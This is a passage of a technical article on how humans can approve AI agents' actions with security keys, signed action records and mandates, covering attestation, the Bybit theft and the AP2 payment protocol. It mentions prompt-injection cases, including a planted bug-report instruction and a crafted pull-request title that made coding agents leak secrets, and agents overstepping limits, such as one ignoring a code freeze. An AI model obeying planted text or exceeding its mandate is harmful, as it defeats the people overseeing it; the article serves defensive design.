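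At Level 3, Temoshok and colleagues require hardware that isolates the keys and prevents anyone from extracting them. They rule out synced passkeys because a key must be exportable to be synced. The user also needs a second factor, such as a PIN, a password or a fingerprint.

Level 3 is a good specification for an approver's device, but like OpenAI's rule it covers logins rather than individual actions. A Level 3 session can last up to 12 hours, although NIST recommends ending it after 15 idle minutes. NIST also accepts one-time codes, not just a touch, as showing authentication intent, because a person normally has to read the code and type it in. That reasoning fails if the agent can read the code.

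Losing the device means losing a device-bound passkey, so each approver needs a second registered key in a safe place. Without one, a lost device could stop urgent work, and people will want a weaker fallback, such as a code by text message, which an attacker could then use instead of the passkey.

In an example from W3C, an employer puts a device-bound passkey on a security key in advance, mails the key to the employee and sends a temporary PIN separately. Where agents are involved, this also lets the employer register the passkey on a clean computer that no agent has ever used.

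Synced passkeys are still much better than passwords for ordinary logins, and W3C presents them as the natural choice for consumers. They may also be good enough for approving actions with modest stakes, if the only alternative is a button on the agent's screen. The case for a device-bound key is much stronger for deletions, large payments and changes of authority.

### How the gesture reaches the chip

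Software on the computer cannot operate a security key's touch sensor, but it can influence which request is waiting when the approver touches the key. CTAP lets a computer cancel one request and start another, and a key without a screen looks much the same while it waits for either. An approver who touches a blinking key approves whatever request the key has at that moment.

Confirming an operation securely is harder on a phone or laptop, because its buttons normally report to an operating system that malicious software might control. Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes a physical link from a button to the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that holds keys. A user confirms an operation by pressing the side button twice on an iPhone or iPad with Face ID, or by scanning a finger on a device with Touch ID. Apple designed the link so that even software with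 full control of the operating system cannot fake the gesture. The link is available on the iPhone X and later, the fourth-generation iPad Air and later, Macs with Apple's own chips, all Apple Watches since Series 1 and the Vision Pro headset.

This is Apple's own account of what it set out to build, and the company names only two uses for the link, confirming Apple Pay transactions and finishing the pairing of a Touch ID keyboard with a Mac. It does not mention passkeys for other companies' services, so a designer should not assume that a passkey prompt on an iPhone uses the protected link. Even where the link makes the button press trustworthy, the request to press the button appears in the ordinary user interface, and software might still misrepresent what the user is approving.

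Many Windows laptops keep keys in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can sign without releasing the key. W3C notes that in an authenticator built into a computer, a chip such as a TPM may be more trustworthy than the rest of the authenticator. This is a problem for approvals because the ordinary software around the chip may collect the PIN and set the flags. If it does, malicious software with enough control of the computer might obtain a signature with nobody present. Attestation from the TPM can show that the chip holds the key, but not how a gesture reached it.

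| Approver's device | What a valid response shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attested security key, touch only | Someone touched this key after the service sent the challenge | Who it was, and what they thought they were approving |
| Attested security key with a PIN | The same, and someone entered the right PIN | Whether people share the PIN, or software on the computer recorded it |
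| Attested security key with a fingerprint reader | The same as touch only, and the finger matched one enrolled on the key | Whose fingers people have enrolled, and what the person thought they were approving |
| Apple device using secure intent | By design, someone pressed the button or scanned a finger | Whether the service can use this link at all, and whether the prompt was accurate |
| Laptop passkey in an attested TPM | This computer's chip signed | Whether anyone made a gesture, if software collects it |
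| Synced passkey without attestation | Something with a copy of the key signed | Which device signed, who controls it, and whether anyone was there |

The first three rows assume that the hardware works as its maker intended. For the most serious actions, an attested security key with a fingerprint reader seems best. A touch-only key is a reasonable second choice if the approver keeps it with them. A phone has its own screen, which may matter more than a stronger guarantee about the touch if the agent cannot control the phone.

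### Flaws in the hardware

Attestation shows which model a device is, but not whether that model has a flaw. In 2024, a flaw called EUCLEAK became public in Infineon chips used in some YubiKeys. It was a side channel, meaning that the chip revealed information about its secrets through physical effects such as the time or power it used. Petersson (2026), in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, points out that nobody can update a YubiKey's firmware, its built-in software, after the key leaves the factory. Owners who wanted the flaw fixed in the hardware had to replace the device.

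Because fixed firmware can't be replaced, an attacker can't install a version that signs without a touch, but any flaw also stays in the device for as long as people use it. When an organisation buys the keys, it should therefore budget for replacing all of them at short notice and start keeping a record of who has which model.

Attestation can help a service keep a record of approvers' keys. W3C allows an attestation certificate to state the firmware version, and allows the service to store the whole attestation from registration. When a manufacturer announces a flaw, the service can use this information to find the affected credentials within minutes and ask for replacements. Without it, the service may have to ask every approver to check their key.

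How urgently a flawed key needs replacing depends on what an attacker needs to exploit the flaw. If the attack involves measuring the key's power use, it takes equipment at the key, which an agent in a data centre does not have. Such a flaw matters mainly if someone steals or borrows the key, and the organisation can limit the danger by revoking lost keys promptly. A flaw that software could exploit over USB would be far more serious, because the agent might be running on the computer that the key is plugged into.

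Certification gives some assurance before purchase. NIST's Level 3 requires validation under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment, but only recommends that hardware resist side-channel attacks. A device could therefore meet every mandatory requirement and still have a flaw like EUCLEAK. The FIDO Alliance has its own numbered security levels, and a service can look up a device's level from its model code. Infineon launched a key at one of the higher levels in July 2026 (Liang, 2026, *Infineon launches FIDO Level 3+ security key for passwordless login*).

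A certificate also applies to a particular firmware version, so a buyer may have to choose between validated firmware and the newest. Yubico keeps its FIPS series on version 5.7.4, which has the government validation, while its ordinary keys have moved to 5.8. Version 5.8 adds features that an approval service might want, including a preview of an extension for signing data other than logins, but buyers who need validated hardware have to do without them for now.

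### Weaknesses in current cryptography

All of these protections assume that nobody can work out a private key from the matching public key. Someone who could do that could sign from any computer, set the flags themselves and pass every check without touching the device.

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics rather than in any product. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

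The statement names no algorithms, so it does not show that security keys are affected. Outside experts have looked for clues in an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) published three days earlier. In it, the NSA tells operators of sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography and to list where they use certain older algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, reads it as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Elliptic curves are the mathematical structures behind many modern signatures. Petersson says that one of the 256-bit curves, P-256, is widely used for FIDO credentials.

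Others are less sure. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, notes that the NSA's earlier guidance already called for the larger curve P-384, so the advisory might have read the same way without any new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, makes a similar point about the list, since the NSA usually recommends one algorithm of each type and leaves out others that may be perfectly secure. Perhaps the best evidence for Valsorda's view is Petersson's report that Google plans for Chrome to stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites, on 15 March 2027. That decision does not cover passkeys, and it could be a precaution.

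Nothing public so far is a reason to stop using security keys for approvals. The usual replacement would be an on-screen button, which an agent may already be able to click. But an organisation that runs its own approval service decides which algorithms to accept, and it would be unwise to build a service that can only ever accept P-256. Petersson notes that YubiKeys have supported P-384 for FIDO since firmware 5.6, so a cautious organisation could choose it now if its browsers and other software also support it. Valsorda thinks P-384 might do, but only as a stopgap.

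### Post-quantum security keys

The replacement for these signatures is ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards. Some security keys support it, but Yubico's is still in beta. Yubico's *PQC Beta Program* opened to developers and early adopters on 3 November 2026, with a key that has a new chip, ML-DSA signatures and a new form of attestation. The company says the key is not for production use. Existing YubiKeys cannot add the new algorithms because their firmware cannot be updated, so every approver who has one will eventually need a new device.

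Software has adopted post-quantum signatures faster than hardware keys have. Belfiore (2026), in *1Password rend ses clés d'accès parées pour les attaques post-quantiques*, reported in October that the password manager 1Password has supported passkeys with ML-DSA since version 8.12.44. These passkeys would resist a quantum attack on the signature algorithm, but that does not make 1Password a better choice for approving an agent's actions, because software would still set the presence flag.

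The devices need more than a new signature algorithm. *Passkeys in the post-quantum era* (Thiers, 2026) lists attestation, the certificates behind it, secure channels and the limits of small hardware among the other problems to solve. Attestation is particularly important for approvals. If a device signed approvals with ML-DSA but its attestation still relied on a broken algorithm, an attacker could forge the attestation and register a program as a genuine security key. YubiKeys with firmware 5.8 can already report which attestation formats they support to a computer, which Yubico describes as preparation for later formats.

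A service can make the change gradually by putting ML-DSA first in its list of accepted algorithms and leaving the older ones below it. New devices then use ML-DSA while old ones keep working. The protection is complete only when the service stops accepting the old credentials, because until then an attacker who could break an old algorithm could target an approver who still used it.

Approvals are less exposed than encrypted messages to a future break in the algorithm that protects them. Someone can record an encrypted message today and read it once they can break the encryption. An approval answers a challenge that the service accepts only once, so breaking its algorithm in 2030 would not let anyone repeat a deletion approved in 2026. But if an organisation keeps signed approvals as evidence of who agreed to what, a later break would let someone fabricate an old approval that looked genuine.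 Storing the approvals, with their arrival dates, in a log that nobody can alter would preserve most of their value.

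## Tying the approval to the exact action

A touch on a security key shows that someone pressed it, but not what they meant to approve. The usual challenge is a random number, so only the service's records and the text on the approver's screen link the signature to a particular action. An agent that can change either one can turn a genuine touch into approval for something else.

If the cryptographic signature covers the action itself, it reliably prevents anyone from swapping the action afterwards. It is harder to make sure that the approver sees the same action that the device signs, and one company lost about $1.5 billion in 2025 because the two didn't match.

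### Signing a description of the action

The service should write the description, because it has the information to determine what the request will do and the agent may not. The description needs a fixed form, with the same fields in the same order and one way of writing numbers and dates. Otherwise "4,900" and "4900.00" would describe the same payment but produce different hashes. The description also needs an expiry time and a random number that the service will accept only once.

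Suppose an agent wants to pay a €4,900 invoice from a printing firm called Halden. The agent sends the request to the company's payment service, and the service writes this record:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | Payment |
| Amount | EUR 4900.00 |
| Payee | Halden, account 7731-2207 |
| Single-use number | 16 random bytes |
| Expires | 14:10 UTC, 7 December 2026 |

The approval then takes four steps.

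1. The service computes h = SHA-256(record) and sends the record and h to the approver's browser, with h as the challenge.
2. The approver reads the record and touches the key.
3. The key signs the authenticator data joined to SHA-256(client data), as it would for a login. The client data contains h, so the signature depends on every character of the record.
4. The service checks the signature, hashes the record it is about to carry out, and compares the result with the challenge in the client data. If they match, the record has not expired and the number is unused, it marks the number as used and pays.

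If malicious software changes the account to 7731-9915 after the touch, the service hashes the changed record, gets a different value and rejects the payment. If the software also puts the new hash into the client data, the signature no longer matches, and a new signature requires another touch. Resending the original approval also fails, because the service has already used its number.

A careful service could get much of this protection from a random challenge by recording which action each challenge belongs to. With the hash, a separate program that makes the payments, or an auditor years later, can check the approval without trusting that record.

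The hash protects only what is in the record. If the record contains only "invoice 1182", the agent can edit the invoice after the approval, so the record should also include the amount and the account number. Similarly, an approval to deploy code should identify the exact version by its hash instead of "the latest version".

A record can also be exact but useless to the approver. At PocketOS, a volume's ID would have identified exactly what the agent was about to delete, but few people would have recognised it. The approver would have needed to see that the volume held the production database. If the service includes the agent's reason for the request, the screen should label that reason as the agent's.

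### An ordinary WebAuthn signature

The method in the example requires changes only to the service's software, with no new hardware or browser. Yubico's *Using WebAuthn for Signing* describes the same idea for documents, using the document's hash in place of the random challenge. Yubico advises services to store everything the browser returns, because nobody can check the signature later without the client data and the authenticator data. The service also has to keep the payment record, since nobody can work out the payment from its hash.

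The single-use number matters more for payments than for documents. A document's hash is the same every time, so someone could reuse an old signature. Reusing a contract's signature does little harm, but reusing a payment's could mean paying twice. A fresh random number in the record makes the hash as hard to predict as an ordinary challenge.

W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) gives three objections to putting payment details in the challenge. The field is meant to prevent replay, every bank would have to invent its own format, and the browser doesn't show the user what the challenge represents. The single-use number largely resolves the first objection, and a company with one approval service can define its own format. The missing display is still a weakness, because the approver sees only what the web page shows, and malicious code in the page could show one payment while requesting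 a signature for another.

### Secure Payment Confirmation

With Secure Payment Confirmation (SPC), the browser, rather than the web page, shows the payee, the amount and the card or account in its own window. It then adds these details to the client data, which the approver's device signs. The challenge goes back to being a random number. Code in the web page cannot skip the window or change the details in the client data.

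A shop can start this process on behalf of the customer's bank, so the bank has to check the details afterwards. In W3C's example, a dishonest shop tells the bank that a purchase costs $100 but has the browser show the customer $1. The customer approves and the signature is valid, so a bank that checked only the signature would miss the fraud. But the signed data contains the $1, so the bank can compare the two amounts and refuse the payment.

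The same comparison would catch an agent that requested one payment and had the approver's browser show another. But SPC has no fields for a deletion or a permission change, and it protects against a malicious website rather than a malicious program that controls the browser. The draft defines a testing mode in which the browser acts as if the user had accepted the payment window, although the device still has to sign. An approver should therefore not use a browser that an agent can operate.

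It is also unclear how well SPC works with security keys. Yubico lists it as a feature of YubiKey 5.8. But under the W3C draft dated 2 July 2026, the browser looks for an authenticator built into the computer or phone, and reports SPC as unavailable if there isn't one that can verify the user. A company planning to use SPC with separate keys should test them in its own browsers before buying many.

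For synced passkeys, the draft adds a second key that the browser keeps on one device. Both keys sign the payment details, so a bank can notice when a familiar passkey is used on an unfamiliar device. The draft allows but does not require the browser to keep this second key in secure hardware.

### The previewSign extension

Yubico (2026) launched YubiKey 5.8 on 21 July and promoted it partly as a way to approve what AI agents do. The relevant feature is a preview of a WebAuthn extension called previewSign. Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* explains that the device creates a signing key separate from the login key and uses it to sign exactly the bytes it receives. Each signature requires a touch. The software normally hashes the record first and sends the hash to the device.

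Anyone with the public key can then check the signature with a standard cryptographic library. This is useful if the system that carries out the action, such as one that checks signatures on software releases, doesn't support WebAuthn. The service can also derive any number of new public keys without the device, and nobody can tell from the keys that they belong to the same YubiKey. That protects privacy in digital identity wallets, but it is less useful to a company that wants to know who approved a payment.

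Yubico's *Code and connections* describes a hackathon where several teams used previewSign to require a touch before an agent could transfer money or modify a database. Two projects, ActionSeal and SpendGuard, hashed the payee, amount, action and a single-use number. Changing one byte after the approval made the signature check fail. This shows the method works in a prototype, but an ordinary WebAuthn signature over the same hash would also have detected the change.

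The extension is not ready for real approvals. Yubico warns developers not to use it in production because it and its algorithm will change before general release. Delitz (2026), in *Passkey Signing*, reported in September that no stable browser supported it, so developers have to use Yubico's software tools. When W3C finished WebAuthn Level 3 in August, the standards blog self issued still listed the signing extension as a proposed change, and Yubico hopes to see it in Level 4. The preview also works only with P-256, the curve that Valsorda suspects is weaker than people thought, so a company that chose P-384 for its logins cannot yet use it to sign approvals.

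### What the missing wrapper did

Besides the challenge, an ordinary WebAuthn signature covers the site identifier, the flags, the counter, the type of request and the page's address. A previewSign signature covers none of these unless the service puts them in the record.

The flags are the most serious loss, because an individual signature no longer includes any report of a touch. emlun (2024), a Yubico developer who wrote the proposal, explains that the device instead sets whether a key requires a touch or PIN check when it creates the key, and nobody can relax that rule later. The device's attestation covers the rule, but the proposal also allows keys that sign unattended, so a service that skips attestation cannot tell whether anyone touched the device. In ordinary WebAuthn, the service uses attestation to decide whether to believe the flags, but in previewSign, attestation is the only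 evidence of a touch or PIN check.

Without the site identifier, a signature does not show which site asked for it or why. The extension ties each signing key to one site, and emlun kept the signing key separate from the login key so that a website could not use the extension to get a login signature for another site. But if a payment system and a software release system accept the same key and their records look alike, an approval meant for one might work on the other. The service can prevent this by putting its own name and the type of action in every record, and by using a different key for each purpose.

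| Method | What the device signs | Who shows the details | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebAuthn with the action's hash as the challenge | The hash, inside the usual wrapper | The service's web page | Works with current browsers and keys |
| Secure Payment Confirmation | Payment details and a random challenge, inside the usual wrapper | The browser | W3C draft, for payments only |
| previewSign | The bytes it receives, with no wrapper | Whatever program the developer writes | Preview, not for production |

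A company building an approval service now should probably use ordinary WebAuthn with the hash as the challenge. This covers every kind of action and keeps the flags, but the company still has to find a screen it can trust.

### Sending the request to a separate device

One way to get a better screen is to send the request to a device that the agent does not run on. The design that IBM, Auth0 and Yubico announced in March 2026 does this with the Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) standard. *Asynchronous authorization*, from Auth0, describes Auth0's part of the design.

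1. The agent's server software decides that it needs approval and sends Auth0 a request that identifies the approver. It can attach a structured description of the action, but this is optional.
2. Auth0 returns a request number, and the agent's software uses it to keep checking for an answer.
3. Auth0 notifies the approver, usually through its Guardian phone app. A company can also turn on email, which Auth0 considers less secure because of phishing.
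4. The approver accepts or refuses.
5. If the approver accepts, Auth0 gives the agent's software an access token, and the agent carries out the action.

In the joint design, a policy engine on IBM's side decides which actions need approval. The approver sees a message such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X" and taps a YubiKey.

Kaul, an IBM partner who co-wrote Yubico's description, claims the tap proves that the approver is physically present, that nobody can replay or remotely manipulate the authorisation, and that the authorisation belongs to a specific verified identity. An attested key and a fresh challenge support the claims about presence and replay. The identity claim depends on who holds the key and knows its PIN. The claim about remote manipulation is too strong, because the description of the transfer comes from the agent's side. Neither Kaul nor Auth0 states that the YubiKey's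 signature covers the amount or the payee, so the tap might show only that the approver logged in and accepted something.

The access token is another weak point if it simply gives permission to make payments, because the agent could get approval for one transfer and use the token for another. If the payment service receives the approved details from Auth0, it can prevent this by refusing any request that doesn't match them. A company that leaves out the optional description loses this protection. The service should also accept each approval only once.

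Without the description, the approver has to rely on a short message. Auth0's *User Authorization with CIBA* limits it to 64 characters and allows letters, digits and a few punctuation marks, but no dollar sign. That is enough for a payee and an amount, but not for a list of files to delete.

CIBA was also designed for cases where someone can see both devices. The standard (Fernandez et al.) gives the example of a bank teller's computer and a customer's phone. The OpenID Foundation's *CIBA*, a discussion of the standard's security, warns that if several requests are similar, users can be sure which one they are approving only by comparing the messages on both devices. When an agent works in the background, there may be no second message to compare.

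Even so, a phone that the agent cannot control is a much better place to read a request than the computer where the agent runs. The design would be stronger if the payment service wrote the description itself, sent it straight to the phone and required the YubiKey to sign the description's hash.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. No AI agent was involved, but the approvers were in the same position as someone who approves an agent's request on a screen the agent controls.

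Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, one whose keys stay offline. At least three people had to sign each transfer out of it, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). The signers prepared transactions on a website called Safe{Wallet} and signed them with hardware wallets, small devices that hold cryptocurrency keys much as a security key holds login keys.

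The attackers broke into a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and altered the website's code, but the site continued to work normally for everyone except Bybit. When Bybit's signers opened what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, their devices received a different transaction that would give the attackers control of the cold wallet. The signers approved it, and the attackers emptied the wallet. The FBI attributes the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that investigators had recovered or frozen about $40 million.

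The cryptography worked as designed. The keys stayed in the devices, people approved each signature, and the signatures covered exactly the transaction that took effect. If someone had changed that transaction after the signing, the signatures would have failed, as they do for the altered payment to Halden. But the attackers changed it before the signing, so the signatures protected the attackers' version. All three signers also relied on the same website, a problem covered in the section on requiring two people.

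Engineers call this blind signing, which means approving data that the device does not show in an understandable form. Andrew Fierman of the analysis firm Chainalysis told Communications of the ACM that the signers approved the transaction without checking the full details on the device. Rivas and colleagues agree that the signers approved it blindly, but show why even a check might have missed the problem. Some hardware wallets can display the fields of such a transaction. The most important change was in one short field, the type of operation, and noticing it could have prevented the theft. But the rest of the data was hard to read, and Bybit had deliberately approved a transaction with the same type of operation in January.

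Telling signers to be more careful is therefore a weak fix. Rivas and colleagues argue that designers should expect people to sign blindly and plan for it.

### Repairs for the display problem

The most direct fix is a device that shows the action in plain language, but this works only if the action is simple enough to show. Bybit's wallet could run almost any instruction, and no small screen can explain them all. Rivas and colleagues suggest that a wallet limited to the few kinds of transfer Bybit needed could have shown each one clearly. Similarly, when an agent requests approval, a phone can show "pay €4,900 to Halden" but not what a 300-line script will do. If an approver often has to approve scripts, the service should offer narrower operations instead.

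An approver whose security key has no screen needs a separate phone or computer as a trusted display. That device should get the record directly from the service and generate the on-screen text from the same record it hashes. If the approval app runs on a phone that the agent can also control, the approver can't trust what it displays.

Even an accurate screen may not be enough, because the person approving an agent's request often doesn't know independently what the correct details are. Bybit's signers at least knew what transfer they intended to make, but someone approving the payment to Halden may not know the firm's account number. The service can help by warning that the company has never paid this account before. A later section considers whether people read such warnings.

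Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends another repair, in which signers compute the hash of the intended transaction on a separate, secure computer and compare it with the hash on the hardware wallet. A mismatch would have exposed the Bybit transaction even if nobody could read it. The comparison is tedious because a SHA-256 hash is usually written as 64 characters, and Trail of Bits wants signers to check all of them. It also requires a device that displays the hash, so it doesn't work with a security key that has no screen. Someone with such a key would do better to plug it into the secure computer and approve the action there.

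Software can make some of these checks without relying on anyone's attention. Rivas and colleagues think an internal service that compared each transaction with fixed policies might have prevented the theft. Trail of Bits suggests restricting where the wallet can send money, delaying transfers so that staff have time to react, and disabling the feature that let a transaction change the wallet's code. The firm acknowledges that it inferred parts of its account of Bybit's practices from public facts.

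Bybit already had an AI system that looked for suspicious withdrawals. Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point told Communications of the ACM that such systems can miss a transaction approved by people with the right authority, because it looks normal. A fixed rule allowing the wallet to send money only to Bybit's own accounts would not have depended on how normal the transaction looked. Such a rule has to run somewhere the attacker cannot change and cover everything the wallet can do.

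After the theft, Safe{Wallet} added a check on its servers that rejects a proposed transaction if the signature does not match it. Rivas and colleagues confirmed that the check works, but they point out that it cannot stop attackers who control the website's code from changing what signers see.

Since 2019, European Union payment rules have required a form of signed approval called dynamic linking. For an online payment, the payer has to see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code has to be specific to both. If either one changes, the code becomes invalid. Payment companies also have to protect the displayed details from tampering. W3C designed SPC partly to provide proof that the user saw and agreed to the details, which some regulations may require.

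Dynamic linking is a good model for an agent's payments, but it would not have covered the transaction Bybit's signers approved, which changed who controlled the wallet. The attackers then moved the money without needing the signers again. An approval service that checks only amounts and payees could have the same gap if an agent asks to add a payee or raise a spending limit. The signed record should therefore always include the type of action and, for a change of authority, who gains which permission and for how long.

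## Signing limits in advance instead of approving each action

A signed approval covers one action, so an agent that opens 40 pull requests a day would need 40 touches of a security key. A person can avoid most of them by signing a mandate, a statement that limits what an agent may do, where and until when. The agent then works without asking as long as it stays inside the limits. But the person is agreeing to actions they have not seen, including some nobody has thought of yet.

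### The parts of a mandate

A useful mandate has five parts:

- the agent's public key
- the services the agent may use, and the actions it may take there
- the actions that still need a fresh approval
- an expiry time
- rules for passing work to other agents

Binding a mandate to the agent's private key makes it safer than a bearer secret. Someone who copies the mandate can read it but can't use it, because the service also requires a signature that only that key can produce.

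Something outside the agent has to enforce the limits, and Replit's code freeze had no such enforcement. A service that checks each action against the mandate will reject a forbidden one regardless of the model's output.

### The Agent Authenticator

The most complete design for coding agents is the Agent Authenticator, which Ganesan proposed in November 2026. Ganesan has not built a full version, so there are no measurements of its speed, its security or how people use it.

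The design treats the agent as untrusted and separates it from two other pieces of software, the runtime and the authenticator. The runtime launches the agent and controls its network connections. The authenticator runs as a separate process with its own privileges and keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware, so the agent never holds them. When the agent requests a signature, the authenticator checks the request against the mandate and signs only what it permits.

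The runtime, rather than the model, supplies the site identifier for each signature, taking it from the live encrypted connection much as a browser does for a passkey. If a planted instruction causes the model to treat an attacker's server as GitHub, the runtime still supplies the server's real address, and the authenticator has no key for that address. This does not stop an attacker from misusing the real GitHub through an agent whose mandate covers it.

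An agent gets a different key for each service. On a laptop the key lasts until the mandate expires or someone revokes it, and in the cloud it lasts for one task. The authenticator translates each manufacturer's attestation into one of four assurance levels, so that services can judge how well a device protects these keys.

| Level | Where the agent's keys are |
|---|---|
| AL0 | In ordinary software |
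| AL1 | In the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or the agent has only a cloud provider's workload identity |
| AL2 | In dedicated secure hardware, such as a TPM, on a computer whose other software is not isolated |
| AL3 | In a protected environment that also isolates the agent's code and measures the runtime |

A service can then write a rule such as "publishing requires AL2 and human approval" without knowing about every brand of chip. A laptop would typically reach AL2, which prevents the key from being copied, but other programs on the laptop might still ask the authenticator to use it. The authenticator therefore signs only for processes it launched, though an attacker with administrator rights can defeat this software check. An agent manipulated by prompt injection also passes the check, because the authenticator launched it, so the mandate is the only restraint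 on that agent.

### Registration and step-up approval

An agent registers with a service before it can do anything there.

1. The runtime asks the service to register the agent, and the service returns a random number.
2. The authenticator creates a key pair for that service and an attestation tied to the number.
3. The authenticator shows the approver a draft mandate in plain language, on the computer or on a phone.
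4. The approver signs the mandate with a passkey, using the mandate's hash as the challenge, as for a single approval.
5. The service checks the attestation, the approver's signature and the mandate. It then stores the agent's public key with the person's account, as a credential it can revoke separately.

Step 3 needs a trusted display even more than a single approval does, because one misleading screen could authorise a whole day of actions.

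When the agent later makes a request, the authenticator signs a record containing the site identifier, the service's challenge, the mandate's hash, the assurance level, a counter and the action. Two flags in the record show whether the action is within the mandate and whether a person approved this specific action.

If the mandate requires a fresh approval, the authenticator first sends a summary of the action to the approver's device, and the approver's passkey signs the record's hash. Ganesan calls this a step-up. The service does not have to rely on either flag, because it has the registered mandate and can check the approver's signature itself. If every check passes, the service issues a short-lived access token tied to the agent's key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without that key.

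An agent can pass work to a second agent only if its mandate allows this, and the second agent's mandate can only be narrower. In symbols, for a parent mandate P and a child mandate C:

services(C) ⊆ services(P), actions(C) ⊆ actions(P), expiry(C) ≤ expiry(P), minimum level(C) ≥ minimum level(P).

Each rule carries over from one mandate to the next, so the tenth agent in a chain has no more authority than the first. Each agent's key also needs its own attestation.

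The rules leave two gaps that a builder would have to close. They do not cover the list of actions that need fresh approval, so a child mandate should have to keep every item on the parent's list that it still allows. They also do not cover combined spending. If an agent with a $200 allowance creates ten sub-agents with $200 each, every child mandate is within the parent's limit, but the sub-agents can spend $2,000 together. The service has to count all of their spending against the original $200.

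### One mandate, three requests

Suppose a developer starts an agent at 09:00 and wants it to work on two repositories until the end of the day.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Agent keys | One for the code host and one for the package registry |
| Minimum protection | AL2 |
| Allowed without asking | Read code and open pull requests in shop-web and shop-docs |
| Needs a fresh touch | Publish the package shop-widgets |
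| Passing work on | Not allowed |
| Expires | 17:00 today |

Each key works at only one service, so the developer would probably sign two mandates, one for the code host and one for the registry.

At 10:20 the agent asks to open a pull request in shop-web. The authenticator checks that the mandate allows this action in this repository, then signs. The code host repeats the checks and opens the pull request, and nobody interrupts the developer.

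At 14:05 the agent asks to publish version 2.4.1 of shop-widgets. The authenticator escalates the request by sending the package name, the version and the hash of the files to the developer's phone. The developer was expecting this release and touches a security key to approve it. The signature covers only this publication, so the agent can't use it for version 2.4.2.

At 15:30 the agent reads a bug report in which a stranger has planted an instruction to open a pull request in a third repository, payroll. The mandate doesn't list payroll, so the authenticator refuses the request and records the attempt. It doesn't ask the developer, who might otherwise approve the request by mistake after a long day of prompts.

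The example assumes that the code host and the registry can check mandates. For services that can't, Ganesan would have the authenticator obtain an ordinary token through a broker and keep that token away from the model. Only the authenticator would then enforce the limits, and anyone who found another token for the same account could get around those limits.

### Would it have stopped past incidents?

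Ganesan compares the design with five incidents and expects that it would have blocked three: the theft of credentials through Nx, the npm worm, and a 2026 attack called Comment and Control, in which a crafted pull request title made coding agents leak a repository's secrets. Ganesan expects that it would have contained the other two, the GitHub demonstration and a group of exploits that disabled coding agents' own safeguards. Ganesan describes these outcomes as qualitative judgements drawn from incident reports and the design, and nobody has rerun the attacks against a working system.

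The judgements also assume that people have adopted the design completely. The Nx malware would have found nothing to steal only if developers had removed every old token from their disks. The worm would have needed a touch for each publication only if the registry had stopped accepting old publishing tokens. In the GitHub demonstration, a mandate would have kept the agent out of the private repositories if it covered only the public one, but not if the owner had listed every repository for convenience.

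### Payments with no human present

Payment companies are further along with mandates than the makers of coding tools. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 and version 0.2 in April 2026. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a payment mandate for how it pays. Either mandate can be closed, authorising one exact purchase, or open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to choose.

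When the user is present, they see the final purchase and approve it, which works like the signed approvals for single actions. The "human not present" mode is for requests such as buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. AP2's *Flow Examples* describe it in roughly these steps:

1. The shopping agent drafts the open mandates, which include its own public key.
2. A trusted surface, a screen that no language model operates, shows them to the user. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs.
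3. The user leaves. The agent later fills a cart, and the merchant signs a description of its contents.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that cart with its own key and sends them with the open ones.
5. The credential provider, which supplies the payment details, checks the payment limits. The merchant checks the limits on what the agent may buy.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists limits on the payee, payment method, amount, date, total budget and how often the agent may pay. In its worked example, an open mandate allows up to $200 at one merchant for an hour, and 13 seconds later the agent signs a $199 payment.

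AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a service to treat any limit it does not understand as failed. The merchant or credential provider can then bring the user back to approve the exact purchase. This resembles Ganesan's step-up, except that the companies handling the payment decide when to ask, instead of following a list that the user signed.

The AP2 specification is still unclear about the units for spending limits. It defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one example gives it as 100.50, and it does not specify a unit for the budget limit. If the software that writes a budget uses cents and the software that checks it uses dollars, the agent can spend a hundred times what the user intended.

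AP2 also requires less of hardware than Ganesan does, and its fingerprint check is only an example. AP2 lets the agent's provider sign mandates with the provider's own key after its app gets the user's consent. The signature shows that the provider vouches for the user's consent, which is weaker evidence than a signature from the user's own device. None of the payment limits covers where the agent keeps its key, and version 0.2 treats passing mandates between shopping agents as out of scope.

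### Verifiable Intent

*Verifiable Intent* (2026) is a draft format for proving afterwards what a user authorised. Mastercard developed it with Google to work with AP2. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that sets out who may do what, and Verifiable Intent as the evidence.

The format has up to three layers of signatures. A credential provider signs a statement, valid for about a year, that identifies the key on the user's device. The user uses that key to sign either a final purchase, valid for about 15 minutes, or a set of limits for an agent, valid for 24 hours to 30 days. If the user signs limits, the agent adds its own signature for each purchase, valid for about five minutes. The payment network and the merchant each see only the parts they need.

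Thirty days is a long time for a signed authorization to stay valid when the agent reads strangers' web pages. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, which is better, although someone waiting for a price to drop may need several weeks.

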